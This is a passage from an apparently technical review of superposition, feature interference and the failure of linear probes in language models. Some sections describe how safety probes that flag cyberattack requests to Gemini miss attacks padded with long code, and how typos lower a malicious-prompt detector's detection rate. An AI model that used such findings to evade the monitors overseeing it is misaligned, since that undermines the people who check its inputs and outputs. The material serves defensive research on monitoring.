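Their mathematics includes the quantity needed to test the prediction. They split the training error into parts L₀, L₁, L₂ and so on, where L_k is the error on inputs with exactly k active features. Plotting L_k against k for one trained network would come close to a direct test. They worked out L₁ and left the parts with more active features to the reader, because most inputs have at most one active feature when features are sparse. With five features at 90% sparsity, for example, 92% of inputs have none or one. Ivanitskiy and colleagues hold the directions fixed and vary the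 density, but they prove theorems about idealised directions and do not measure trained networks.

### Features that always occur together

Elhage and colleagues also tried sets of features that are always active together but with unrelated strengths. With ten dimensions and two sets of ten features, the network learned nearly perpendicular directions for the features within each set, though directions from different sets overlapped. They suggest that if real networks do the same, researchers could analyse text of a particular kind as if there were no superposition.

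This arrangement would matter a great deal for a density test. Suppose that it is exact, and that a probe reads one feature from the first set while all ten features of that set are active with strength 1. The other nine cause no interference. If five randomly chosen features from the second set replace five of those nine, ten features are still active, so the density is the same. But the squared overlaps between the probe and the ten directions of the second set add up to 1, so the five new features cause a squared interference of about 0.5 on average if their overlaps have mixed signs. This gives a typical error of about 0.7, against a signal of 1.

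With less space, when three pairs of co-occurring features had to fit into two dimensions, the networks placed the two vectors in each pair side by side. As the data became denser, the networks merged more of the pairs, each into a single direction, and they had merged all three once features were active on a quarter to a half of inputs. For a merged pair, the activation encodes only the sum of the two features' strengths, so no readout can determine which feature is stronger.

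### Words from Wikipedia

Features in real text are rarely either fully independent or always active together. Prieto and colleagues built a setting, which they call bag-of-words superposition, that has realistic correlations but in which they still knew every feature. The features are the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words. Each sample is a block of 20 consecutive records (lines or paragraphs), and a feature is active with strength 1 if its word appears anywhere in the block, however often. The autoencoder has the same ReLU readout as before. They trained it on about 1.6 million blocks and validated it on 180,000.

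Interference can help when features occur together. Suppose two features always co-occur, and a model stores both in one dimension with the same sign and length 1/√2. Each readout is then ½z₁ + ½z₂. If both features are active, the readout is 1, with half coming from the feature itself and half from interference. If neither is active, it is 0. The linear readout is perfect without a ReLU, even though the two directions are identical. But if feature 1 appears alone, both readouts are ½, which is too low for feature 1 and too high for feature 2.

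Prieto and colleagues prove more generally that if the strengths of all the features vary in no more than d independent ways, a linear autoencoder can reproduce every input exactly. Feature i itself then contributes |a_i|² z_i to its readout, and interference from the other features supplies the remaining (1 − |a_i|²) z_i. They call this interference constructive because it is proportional to the signal. Real text satisfies the condition only roughly, so some harmful interference remains, and the ReLU and a negative bias can remove part of it.

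Weight decay and a narrow layer both favour this arrangement, which relies on co-occurrence, over one that keeps features apart and filters out the interference. Weight decay is a training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which here is the sum of the squared lengths of the representation vectors. Filtering requires a length of about 1 for every stored feature, so storing all 10,000 words has a penalty of about 10,000. Relying on co-occurrence has a penalty of only d, which was 1,000 in one of the networks. A narrow layer has too few dimensions to keep the features apart.

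The trained networks fit this account. With 200 dimensions, the word vectors clustered by topic, such as sports or proper names. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. They also trained networks on 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a circle, as those of months do. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network does. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs, and with twelve, it gave each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others.

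Topic clusters and circles also appeared with a different collection of web text, and in a small transformer (the kind of network behind language models) trained to predict which words had appeared so far. Language models trained with weight decay show similar structures, though possibly for a different reason.

### December, Christmas and the other months

If "Christmas" is the only active word, its readout is 0.2 instead of 1. Other active words, such as "December" and "Day", supply much of the difference. In 81% of the validation blocks that contain "Christmas", the readout was more accurate with the interference from the other words than without it. The effect is even stronger for "Beatles", which is almost unreadable on its own, but in context the readout explains more than half of its variance. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure that tends to appear near "barometric", the other words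 helped in every validation block.

The network also has to avoid a positive readout for "Christmas" when a block contains only related words, such as "December". The negative bias lowers the "Christmas" readout in every block, and the ReLU sets it to zero in blocks with only related words. The readout is therefore also low when "Christmas" appears in an unusual context, and appearing alone is the most unusual context.

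The months lie roughly on a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months appear together more often than distant ones. "Christmas" points towards December. If the circle is exact and December contributes c to the Christmas readout, November and January, 30 degrees away on either side, contribute about 0.87c each. September and March contribute nothing, and June contributes −c. All twelve contributions then add up to zero.

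Prieto and colleagues found that the twelve months' effects on the readout of "Christmas" nearly cancel in the trained network too. A block that names every month therefore does not cause a false reading of "Christmas", but when "Christmas" is present, the readout loses the help that December alone would have given. Going from one active month to twelve adds eleven active features but removes nearly all of the months' interference.

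A linear decoder, with no ReLU, explained 98% of the months' variance, even though the months lay on a circle and no two were perpendicular. This qualifies the earlier point that a single probe cannot read a position on a circle, because here each month is a separate yes-or-no feature and the circle reflects which months appear together.

A network can also produce a circle or a map because it stores numbers, such as coordinates. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the compass direction from one American city to another. A linear probe explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of cities it had not seen. Co-occurrence could not account for this result, because each pair of cities appeared only once. Finding out why a set of directions has a particular shape therefore requires checking whether the shape matches the co-occurrences in the data.

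Most words were harder to read than the months. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder met the readout quality threshold of 0.5 for the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder, and about 5,400 were in neither group. Words often sat in the right topic cluster even when their readout explained less than 30% of their variance, so a sensible arrangement of directions is poor evidence that a network represents each feature accurately.

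### Equally dense inputs with different combinations

The 81% figure applies to combinations of words like those seen in training. Every run of 20 consecutive records is a sample, so neighbouring samples share 19 of their 20 records. Unless the split kept neighbours together, most validation samples have a near-copy in the training data. Prieto and colleagues note that interference will match the signal less well on test samples whose correlations differ from those in training.

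The covariance formula covers the spread of a readout among inputs with the same label. If another feature is related to the one being read, its interference also changes the gap in readout between inputs with and without the feature being read, which can increase or reduce the separation.

Suppose the Christmas readout receives 0.5 from "Christmas", 0.5 from "December" and noise with a spread of 0.16 from a hundred unrelated features. (These numbers are invented. The bias is left out because it shifts all readings equally.) Half the test blocks contain "Christmas".

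| Where "December" appears | Gap | Spread | Separation (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nowhere | 0.50 | 0.16 | 3.2 |
| in 80% of blocks with "Christmas" and 10% of the others | 0.85 | 0.24 | 3.6 |
| in 45% of both kinds of block | 0.50 | 0.29 | 1.7 |
| in 10% of blocks with "Christmas" and 80% of the others | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.6 |

The last three rows have the same average number of active features, and "December" appears in 45% of the blocks in each. Compared with no December, the familiar combination improves the readout, the unrelated one roughly halves the separation, and the reversed one nearly eliminates it. The representation vectors and the probe are the same throughout.

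Barin-Pacela and colleagues' tests on unseen combinations of features support the same conclusion, because they changed which features appeared together but not the maximum number of active features. With up to 500 features, linear probes reached an accuracy of 0.83 on these combinations. A method that learned the feature directions from the data and then searched for a few active features to explain each activation reached 0.92.

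Longer passages of ordinary text raise density mostly by adding features that usually co-occur with the tested feature, so the readout may stay level or improve even if interference from unrelated features is growing as predicted. Inserting randomly chosen material may make the readout worse because the usual co-occurring features are missing or misleading, not because more features are active. Isolating the effect of density requires keeping the tested feature's relationship to the other features the same at every value of k.

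## Predicting failures on pairs of concepts from the angle between them

Nobody can list the active features in a real language model, but researchers can choose two concepts, estimate their directions, and check whether the model fails more often when the directions are close. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Adversarial Concept Search*, using small networks trained on artificial commands and language models answering factual questions. The angle between the two directions predicted failures better than chance in nearly every test. This gives some support to the idea that overlapping features interfere, although overlap may also reflect related meanings or the training data. The results provide little evidence about whether readout noise grows with the number of active features.

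### The compositional interference score

The score uses the cosine of the angle between two representation vectors, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For a combination of n concepts,

score = (1/n) × the largest value, over the concepts i, of the sum over the concepts j of |cos(a_i, a_j)|.

The score is high if at least one concept overlaps strongly with the others. With two concepts, the ranking depends only on the cosine between them.

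The sum comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. In the bound that Lu and colleagues use, the width sufficient to recover a combination of features from a noisy activation is proportional to this sum. More concepts add more terms to the sum, so without the division by n, a command with six concepts would usually score higher than one with two, even if the typical overlap were the same. Dividing by n makes the score closer to an average overlap, so combinations of different sizes can be ranked together.

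Estimating the concept vectors is harder than computing the score, because an activation recorded on a question about *1984* reflects the language, the format and the kind of question as well as the book. Suppose two questions share a background vector of length 3, and each adds a concept vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the background. The activations have a cosine of 0.90 if the two concepts are perpendicular, and 0.93 if the concepts have a cosine of 0.3. If the questions had unrelated, perpendicular backgrounds instead, these cosines would be 0 and 0.03. Ranking pairs by the cosine of their raw activations would therefore mostly sort them by whether they share a background.

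Lu and colleagues therefore group the activations into clusters with similar backgrounds and subtract each cluster's average. In the example, this recovers the cosines of 0 and 0.3, as long as the concept vectors within a cluster average to about zero. But the subtraction can remove relevant information. If a cluster contains only questions about authors, its average includes whatever represents "author of", so subtracting it leaves mostly the differences between books.

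### Artificial commands

SCAN is a collection of artificial commands, such as "jump twice", that a network must translate into sequences of actions. Lu and colleagues trained small transformers with widths of 8, 12, 32 and 64 on between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands, always with 100,000 training examples. They tested the networks on new commands. They estimated a concept's vector by averaging the activations over training contexts that contained the concept.

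The networks' accuracy ranged from 17% (width 8, 4% coverage) to 99.9%. Lu and colleagues based their conclusions on those with accuracy between 20% and 99%, because the others had too few successes or failures to rank.

They measured how well the score predicts failures with a precision-recall curve. They ranked the commands from the highest score to the lowest. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of commands so far that the network got wrong, and recall is the share of all its errors that have appeared so far. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect ranking and equals the failure rate for a random one.

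The score beat the random ranking in all 11 networks with reported values for this area. The largest improvement was from 0.297 to 0.459, for a width of 12 and 4% coverage. The smallest was from 0.017 to 0.026, for a width of 32 and 16% coverage. The relationship generally held among commands with the same number of concepts, so the difficulty of long commands doesn't fully explain it. It was weaker for commands with only two concepts, where many errors were of a different kind, such as jumping three times for "jump twice".

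Lu and colleagues knew the whole training set, so they could also compare the score with two simpler predictors, how often the concepts appeared in training and how often they appeared together. Of the three, the score had the strongest correlation with correctness in 11 of 13 networks. Even so, its strongest correlation was only −0.28, which corresponds to about 8% of the variation in correctness.

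The score may mostly capture interference common to all networks trained on the same commands, rather than interference specific to one network. Lu and colleagues compared 75 networks of width 32 that differed only in their random seed. They predicted each network's failures from its own angles, and then from the angles in each of the other 74. Ranked from worst to best predictor, a network's own angles came 42nd out of 75 on average, where chance would give 38th. This difference is statistically significant, but a network's own angles beat another network's only about 55% of the time. These networks made few errors, so the comparison is noisy.

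It is also unclear how much of the overlap in these networks comes from a shortage of dimensions. SCAN's commands use only 13 words, so a network with 32 or 64 dimensions has room to represent them all in perpendicular directions. The network must represent other things too, such as its position in the output. But the arrangement of the words also depended on the training data. They clustered by function when coverage was low, with actions in one group and operators such as "twice" in another, and were more evenly spread when coverage was higher.

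### Two-step questions and facts in other languages

A language model may correctly name the author of *1984* and give George Orwell's birth year, but fail when asked for the birth year of the author of *1984*. Lu and colleagues studied such failures with 26 sets of two-step questions, many of them from Khandelwal and Pavlick's *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025). They kept only questions for which the model answered both steps correctly when asked separately. They computed the score from the model's activations on the two separate steps, without running the combined question.

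In the second task, Lu and colleagues treat answering a factual question in Dutch, for example, as combining a fact with a language. The fact's vector comes from the English version of the question. The language is represented by a set of perpendicular directions that capture most of the variation in activations on ordinary Dutch text. The score is high if the fact's vector overlaps with these directions. They tested ten languages and ranked the facts separately within each, so that differences in how well a model knows each language could not produce the result.

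The table gives results for all three models on two-step questions. For facts, it shows the languages with the largest and smallest improvements in Llama-3.2-3B, followed by the two weakest results in other models.

| Task | Model | Failure rate (random ranking) | Area using the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| Two-step questions | OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
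| Two-step questions | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |
| Facts in Dutch | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.219 | 0.419 |
| Facts in Korean | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.710 | 0.769 |
| Facts in Japanese | Llama-2-7B | 0.398 | 0.412 |
| Facts in Chinese | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.237 | 0.226 |

The score beat a random ranking for every language in Llama-3.2-3B and for 19 of the 20 combinations of language and model in the other two models. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that this model, which was trained on a lot of Chinese, may retrieve some facts directly in Chinese instead of going through English. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

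For two-step questions, the result depends on the centring. Without it, the area for Llama-3.2-3B fell to 0.778, slightly worse than random, and the correlation between score and correctness changed from −0.21 to +0.18. Within a pair of clusters, questions with higher scores still failed more often. But pairs with higher scores tended to be easier, which reversed the correlation when all questions were pooled.

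The result reverses without a processing step, which is reason for some suspicion, especially as Lu and colleagues chose the clusters for Llama-3.2-3B by looking at plots. For the other models, though, they used an automatic clustering method and selected the settings on separate data. The score still worked, so a lucky choice of clusters is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The score identifies groups of difficult questions better than it predicts individual answers. When Lu and colleagues grouped the two-step questions by score, the correlation between score and accuracy was almost 0.9 in magnitude, compared with 0.21 for individual questions. Averaging within groups cancels out most of the effects of other factors that make a question hard.

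In OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy did not rise steadily among the roughly 10% of questions with the highest scores. Lu and colleagues suggest that some of the overlap in these questions may be helpful, as it was for "December" and "Christmas". The score cannot distinguish helpful from harmful overlap.

### Overlap, relatedness and training data

In 4,096 dimensions, superposition requires overlaps of about 0.016. Much larger overlaps need another explanation, and the most obvious is that the concepts are related.

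*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in three models that process both images and text. The more two colours' directions overlapped, the more errors the models made, or the less confident they were, when searching for an object or judging how similar colours were. But similar colours also had similar directions. Any system that represents similar colours similarly would have more trouble picking out orange among red objects than among blue ones, however many dimensions it had. The models had more than 3,500 dimensions, far more than the six needed to make the six colours in the steering experiments perpendicular to one another.

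Relatedness could also affect two-step questions. The answer to the first question is the subject of the second, so a large overlap might mean that the model associates *1984* closely with Orwell. The model might then mix up the two steps because they are similar. This would be a kind of interference, but not one caused by having too many features.

The angle could also indicate which method the model uses to answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that models solve some two-step questions by first working out the intermediate answer, and others with no detectable trace of it. The method a model used was strongly related to the geometry of its word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words. If one method fails more often, angles could predict failures even if interference did not cause them.

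Training frequency is another possibility. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often the subjects and answers of factual relations, such as countries and their capitals, appeared together in training data. The counts correlated at 0.82 with how well a linear map approximated the model's own computation of the answer. Recall also tended to be more accurate where the linear map worked well. Frequent facts may therefore have both more orderly representations and more reliable answers.

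Lu and colleagues reduce this problem by requiring the model to know both steps, but a model can know one fact much more securely than another. They tested frequency directly only on SCAN, explaining that language models' training data are often unavailable and take a lot of computing to search. But the data for the OLMo models are public, and Merullo and colleagues searched about two trillion tokens of them for about 10,000 terms in about a day, using 900 processors. It is therefore feasible to check frequency for the two-step questions in OLMo-7B.

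### Unrelated features that overlap

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2026) tried to separate overlap between features' directions from relatedness in their meanings. They took feature directions from sparse autoencoders for two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, and looked for pairs with overlapping directions but unrelated descriptions. They then steered the model along one feature's direction and measured whether its next-word predictions moved towards words associated with the other feature.

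The predictions changed, and they changed more when the overlap was larger. Regressions that controlled for the similarity of the descriptions gave the same result. In one example from Pythia-70M, steering along a feature for certain surnames raised the probability of "Berlin" by 2.5 percentage points in a sentence about where to travel.

Some effect of this kind is nearly inevitable. If two directions have a cosine of 0.4, adding one to an activation also adds 0.4 times as much of the other. The experiment shows that later layers do not completely remove this unintended component.

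The size of the effect varies greatly. It was at first about a hundred times smaller in GPT-2-Small than in Pythia-70M, and still about ten times smaller after Gong and colleagues excluded features that had little effect even when steered directly. On a second measure, which counts only the probability of the target feature's own words, the two models were similar. Steering vectors constructed from gradients had effects about ten times larger, but these depended much less on the measured overlap. The cosine between two features is therefore a poor guide to the effects of gradient-based steering, though it is useful for the other method.

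The pairs were also more closely related than their descriptions suggested. Gong and colleagues matched 3,800 overlapping pairs with pairs whose descriptions were about equally similar but whose directions barely overlapped. A language model chose the overlapping pair as more closely related 64% of the time. One overlapping pair combined a feature for playing cards with a feature for people who write economic studies, apparently because one of them is named Card.

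### Which features overlap, and how many are active

The k/d law is about the number of active features, whereas Lu and colleagues vary the directions. Every two-step question has two concepts, and every fact in a given language is compared with the same set of language directions, so the number of directions in the score is constant within each of these rankings. Dividing by that number doesn't change the order. On SCAN the number varies, but dividing by it removes most of its influence, as does comparing commands of the same length.

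The score also leaves out every active feature that the experimenters did not name. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, two questions that each combine a pair of concepts with a cosine of 0.2 get the same score. If 25 unrelated features of strength 1 are also active in the first question and 400 in the second, the law gives a noise spread of 0.08 for the first and 0.31 for the second.

The number of active features does appear in the theory behind the score. Lu and colleagues consider a next layer that reads features linearly, with probes that each differ from the ideal by a vector of length at most η. The extra error in any readout is then at most η times the length of the activation. Two perpendicular features of strength 1 give an activation of length 1.41. Raising their cosine to 0.3 increases this to 1.61, or by 14%. A hundred perpendicular features give a length of 10. In this argument,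 the number of active features can matter far more than the angle between any two of them. (The sign of the overlap matters as well. A cosine of −0.3 would shorten the activation to 1.18, but the score treats it the same as +0.3.)

Gong and colleagues did not test the effect of density because they steered along only one interfering feature at a time. They also focused on unusually large overlaps, whereas about 86% of feature pairs in a typical layer of Pythia-70M had a cosine below 0.1. Testing one pair with a large overlap cannot show whether the effects of many small overlaps add up.

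Lu and colleagues compared angles with final answers, and Gong and colleagues compared them with next-word predictions, so neither group measured readout noise. The SCAN results might still allow a rough test of density, by comparing commands with the same average overlap but different numbers of concepts. But longer commands usually require longer outputs, and every additional action is another chance to make a mistake, so lower accuracy on these commands would not be enough to show that their concepts were harder to read.

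## Probes that fail when the surrounding context changes

Probes often do well on text that resembles their training data and badly on text that is longer or about something else. Interference depends on how many features are active in the single activation that a probe reads, so a long prompt doesn't necessarily cause more interference, even though it contains more features than a short one. Most of the known failures have simpler explanations. Some come from how a probe combines its readings of many tokens, and others from a threshold that no longer fits or a probe that learned a different feature than its makers intended.

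### Short and long prompts for Gemini

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect users who ask its model Gemini for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words), while the long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000. They made long attacks by adding whole repositories of ordinary code before a harmful request, after it or on both sides.

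A model computes an activation for every token, so a probe scores each token and then combines the scores into one. The simplest linear probe averages them. An attention probe passes each activation through a small nonlinear network and then takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the activations. Kramár and colleagues set all thresholds on short prompts.

| Probe and how it combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
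|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, highest tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, weighted average, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The two linear probes are trained identically and differ only in how they combine token scores. One averages the scores over the whole prompt. The other keeps a running average that halves the weight of older tokens at each step, and outputs the highest value that average reaches. Using the running average reduced the share of missed long attacks from 99.1% to 1.7%. False alarms rose to 14%, but catching 98% of attacks at that rate shows that the individual token scores contained relevant information, which averaging over the whole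 prompt had obscured.

The attacks that begin with the harmful request are even clearer evidence. Language models process text from left to right, so the code that follows the request cannot change the activations of the request's tokens. Those tokens have the same active features, and the same interference, as they would without the code. The averaging probe missed almost every long attack, so it must have missed most of these too, and interference cannot be the reason.

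Kramár and colleagues also think the problem comes from the signal being diluted. (They write elsewhere that attention probes trigger too often on long prompts, but the attention probe in the table gave no false alarms on long prompts and missed most of the attacks.) Training an attention probe on long prompts solved the problem but took 22 times the training resources. A probe that reported the highest score from any ten-token window did almost as well, even though it was trained only on short prompts.

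### Averages and maxima when the noise is constant

A simple calculation reproduces this pattern without any change in feature density. Suppose every token's activation has 400 active features of strength 1 in 4,096 dimensions, so each token's score has a spread of 0.31. The noise is independent across tokens, and an attack adds 1 to the scores of ten consecutive tokens.

The attack raises the average score by 10/100, or 0.1, in a prompt of 100 tokens, but by only 0.0001 in a prompt of 100,000 tokens. Averaging over n tokens shrinks a local signal as 1/n but the noise only as 1/√n, so the separation S falls from 3.2 to 0.1. A threshold of 0.05, halfway between the average scores with and without the attack in short prompts, is 500 times the signal in long ones.

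Taking the highest score has the opposite problem, because noise alone raises it as the prompt gets longer. The share of noisy scores more than t standard deviations above zero is roughly exp(−t²/2), so the highest of n scores is near the point where n exp(−t²/2) = 1, or t = √(2 ln n). This gives 3.0 standard deviations for 100 tokens and 4.8 for 100,000, slightly above the true averages of about 2.5 and 4.4. The increase is modest for a prompt a thousand times as long, but it is enough to cross a threshold set on short prompts.

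The table shows the resulting errors if the thresholds come from prompts of 100 tokens.

| Score for the whole prompt | 100 tokens: false alarms | 100 tokens: missed attacks | 100,000 tokens: false alarms | 100,000 tokens: missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 5.5% | 5.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Highest token | 1.4% | 1.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Highest average of ten consecutive tokens | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

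Changing the threshold would not make the highest-token score work on long prompts, because the score averages about 1.4 without an attack and 1.5 with one. The ten-token windows work so well because they average out much of the noise without diluting the attack. Real probes gain less from this averaging because neighbouring tokens share many features, so their noise is not independent.

Density still matters in this calculation. With 100 active features per token instead of 400, the highest-token score would give false alarms on about 1% of long prompts instead of all of them. So the false alarms in the Gemini study may well involve interference. But false alarms increase with prompt length even if the interference in each activation stays the same, so the increase is not evidence that density has risen.

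*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measures the 1/n dilution on 5,030 pairs of inputs whose activations differ only at the last token. Averaging over all tokens left the direction of the difference unchanged and divided its length by almost exactly the number of tokens. A probe fitted to short claims therefore receives a weaker signal from long ones.

The argument about maxima also applies inside the model. According to *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), a relevant token in a long context competes with the highest-scoring of many irrelevant tokens, not an average one. "Interference" in that title means competition between tokens, which can occur even if no features overlap.

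Taking the highest score across tokens can work well at moderate lengths. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares detectors of false statements in answers with a median length of about 740 tokens. Detectors that combined evidence from many tokens did better than those that read a single fixed position, and taking the highest score did at least as well as averaging.

### How many features one activation contains

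A longer context can add features to an activation, because attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. A harmful request that follows a million tokens of code might have more active features at each token than the same request alone. But the model doesn't have to copy information from the whole context into every later activation.

Sparse autoencoders give a rough idea of what density depends on. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that fewer autoencoder features are active on common token sequences than on rare ones. The autoencoder in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) can vary the number of features it uses for each token. It used more for tokens that were harder to reconstruct, and only about ten for the marker that begins every text. These counts depend on the autoencoder and may differ from the number of features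 active in the model itself, but they suggest that density varies with the local text, so even prompts of the same length can differ in density.

### A shifted score and a lost ranking

If a new context adds the same fixed feature to every input, it shifts every probe score by the same amount. The old threshold can then fail, but inputs with the tested feature still score higher than inputs without it.

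Researchers often use the AUROC to check whether a probe still ranks inputs correctly in a new context. The AUROC is the chance that a random input with the feature scores higher than a random input without it. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. Unrelated noise moves it towards 0.5 but not below, apart from sampling error. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that inputs with the feature tend to score lower than inputs without it, so something has changed the relationship between the feature and the probe's direction. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which studies detectors of attempts to bypass a model's safety training, measures changes in ranking separately from changes in the detection rate at a chosen threshold.

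A linear readout can keep much of its ability to rank cases in a new domain even when its threshold fails there. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested a linear readout of whether a case complies with a regulation. They fitted it to ten of eleven collections of regulatory and safety cases and tested it on the remaining one, leaving out each collection in turn. The AUROC averaged 0.728, compared with 0.849 when they fitted the readout to the same collection. With the same threshold across domains, false-alarm rates were 77% to 94%. Offsets that differ between domains could explain the false alarms, but not the weaker ranking.

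Researchers need to calculate the AUROC separately for each context, because differing offsets act as noise in pooled data.

### Probes and XOR features

A forum discussion in early 2024 raised the possibility that a single fixed feature could ruin the ranking too. Marks (2024) reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* that linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could read the XOR of two apparently unrelated features, which is active when exactly one of them is. In one example, the features were whether a statement began with "Alice:" and whether it contained "not". A model has no obvious need to represent whether exactly one of these is true.

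Suppose someone trains a probe for feature a only on inputs that lack feature b. The XOR of a and b is active exactly when a is, so the probe uses both the direction for a and the direction for the XOR. If b is later present, the XOR is active exactly when a is *not*, and the two directions have opposing effects on the probe's output.

How much this matters depends on how strongly the model represents the XOR. Let a have strength 1 and the XOR strength c, in perpendicular directions, and let the probe vector be the difference between the average training activations with and without a. The gap in the readout between inputs with and without a is then

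- 1 + c² if b is absent, as in training;
- 1 − c² if b is present.

If the XOR is as strong as the feature, the gap disappears and the ranking becomes random. If it is a third as strong, the gap falls by only about a fifth, from 1.11 to 0.89.

Marks's results suggested that the problem is usually mild. Activations varied less along the XOR direction than along the directions of the basic features, and a truth probe trained on statements beginning with "Alice:" worked on statements beginning with "Bob:". But a probe trained on statements without "not" transferred poorly to statements with it.

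*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) later showed how a network can represent XORs that its task doesn't require. Newgas trained small networks to determine, for every pair among 100 inputs, whether both were active. Each neuron ended up with one of two weights for each input, in no apparent pattern. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, and adding and subtracting the groups' outputs gives whether both inputs are active. A different combination of the same four groups gives the XOR. Reading the XOR requires larger weights than reading a plain feature, so an ordinary probe will tend to use the plain feature.

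These networks also have their own interference problem. In Newgas's approximate analysis, the noise variance of such a computed readout grows with the square of the number of active inputs, whereas for stored features it grows linearly.

### Rankings that reverse

Truth and negation are a case where the XOR really is strong. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) puts each fact into four forms, true or false and with or without "not". Let t_A be the difference between the average activations of true and false statements without "not", and t_N the same difference for statements with it. Half their sum, t_G, is the part of the truth signal that they share. Half their difference, t_P, is the part that changes sign. A probe that points along t_A then has the following gap between true and false negated statements:

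t_A · t_N = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

The ranking reverses whenever t_P is longer than t_G.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that probes trained on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", fail on negated ones in some layers but not in others. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, the AUROC was close to 0, meaning the probes almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. At layer 7, t_P, the truth direction that reverses under negation, explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, while t_G, the truth direction that stays the same, explained only about 10%. The two were about equal at layer 12. By the middle layers t_G dominated, and the probes worked on negated statements too.

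For these statements, the XOR of truth and negation corresponds to whether the city and country match, because a true statement without "not" pairs a city with the right country and a true statement with "not" pairs it with a wrong one. So t_P mostly indicates a match, and a probe in an early layer probably detects matching pairs rather than truth. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found that probes could read the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in every model tested. Several base models, which have only learned to predict text, still failed to use this information in their answers, and further training as assistants corrected this.

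A conversation can also reverse a probe's ranking. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a probe to distinguish factual from non-factual answers in Gemma 3 27B. Telling the model that it was "opposite day" reversed the probe's ranking, so they retrained the probe with such prompts included. They then gave the model a conversation in which an AI discusses its own consciousness. The retrained probe still ranked answers to basic science questions correctly, but it reversed its ranking for questions such as "Do you experience qualia [subjective experiences]?"

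Both kinds of question followed the same conversation. If the conversation had only made the activations denser, both rankings should have become noisier, and noise alone would not have reversed either of them. Lampinen and colleagues suggest instead that the conversation cued the model to play a role. What the model represents as factual would then have changed with the role.

Many less dramatic failures occur because a probe relied on clues that are absent from the new text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points when researchers removed text mentioning the target behaviour. Removing text is unlikely to increase the number of active features. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes for foreign-language writing ability agreed less with human grades on new collections of texts. Average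 agreement fell from 0.587 to 0.379, apparently because the probes had partly learned to recognise particular languages and topics.

### Typos

Typos are a useful comparison because they change a prompt's form but hardly its meaning. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, replaced letters with their keyboard neighbours in prompts for three language models. The activation at the misspelt token turned by 43° to 56° on average, while its length stayed about the same. The effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

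The activation's unchanged length suggests that the typos replaced features instead of adding to them. If they had added features perpendicular to the existing activation, a turn of 43° would have lengthened it by 37%, and a turn of 56° by 79%. The spread of the interference is roughly the activation's length divided by √d, so with the length unchanged, the k/d law predicts little or no extra noise.

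David and colleagues then tested a linear probe that detects malicious prompts by reading the last token of the user's message. With about three typing errors per message, several of them near the end, the probe's detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A new threshold could not restore the original performance, because the typos lowered the scores of malicious prompts and, by a smaller amount, raised those of harmless ones.

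The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but like accuracy, it barely changes while the separation is large. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, these values correspond to separations of 4.1 and 3.4 standard deviations, which would give detection rates of about 96% and 87%, close to the observed ones. For interference alone to reduce the separation this much, the number of active features would have to rise by about 40%, which seems implausible for three typing errors.

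Probes that combined the scores of all tokens lost at most half a percentage point from these errors, because most tokens were unaffected. But when David and colleagues misspelt every second word, a nonlinear probe that averages over all tokens lost 16.8 points, while the single-token probe lost 6.9.

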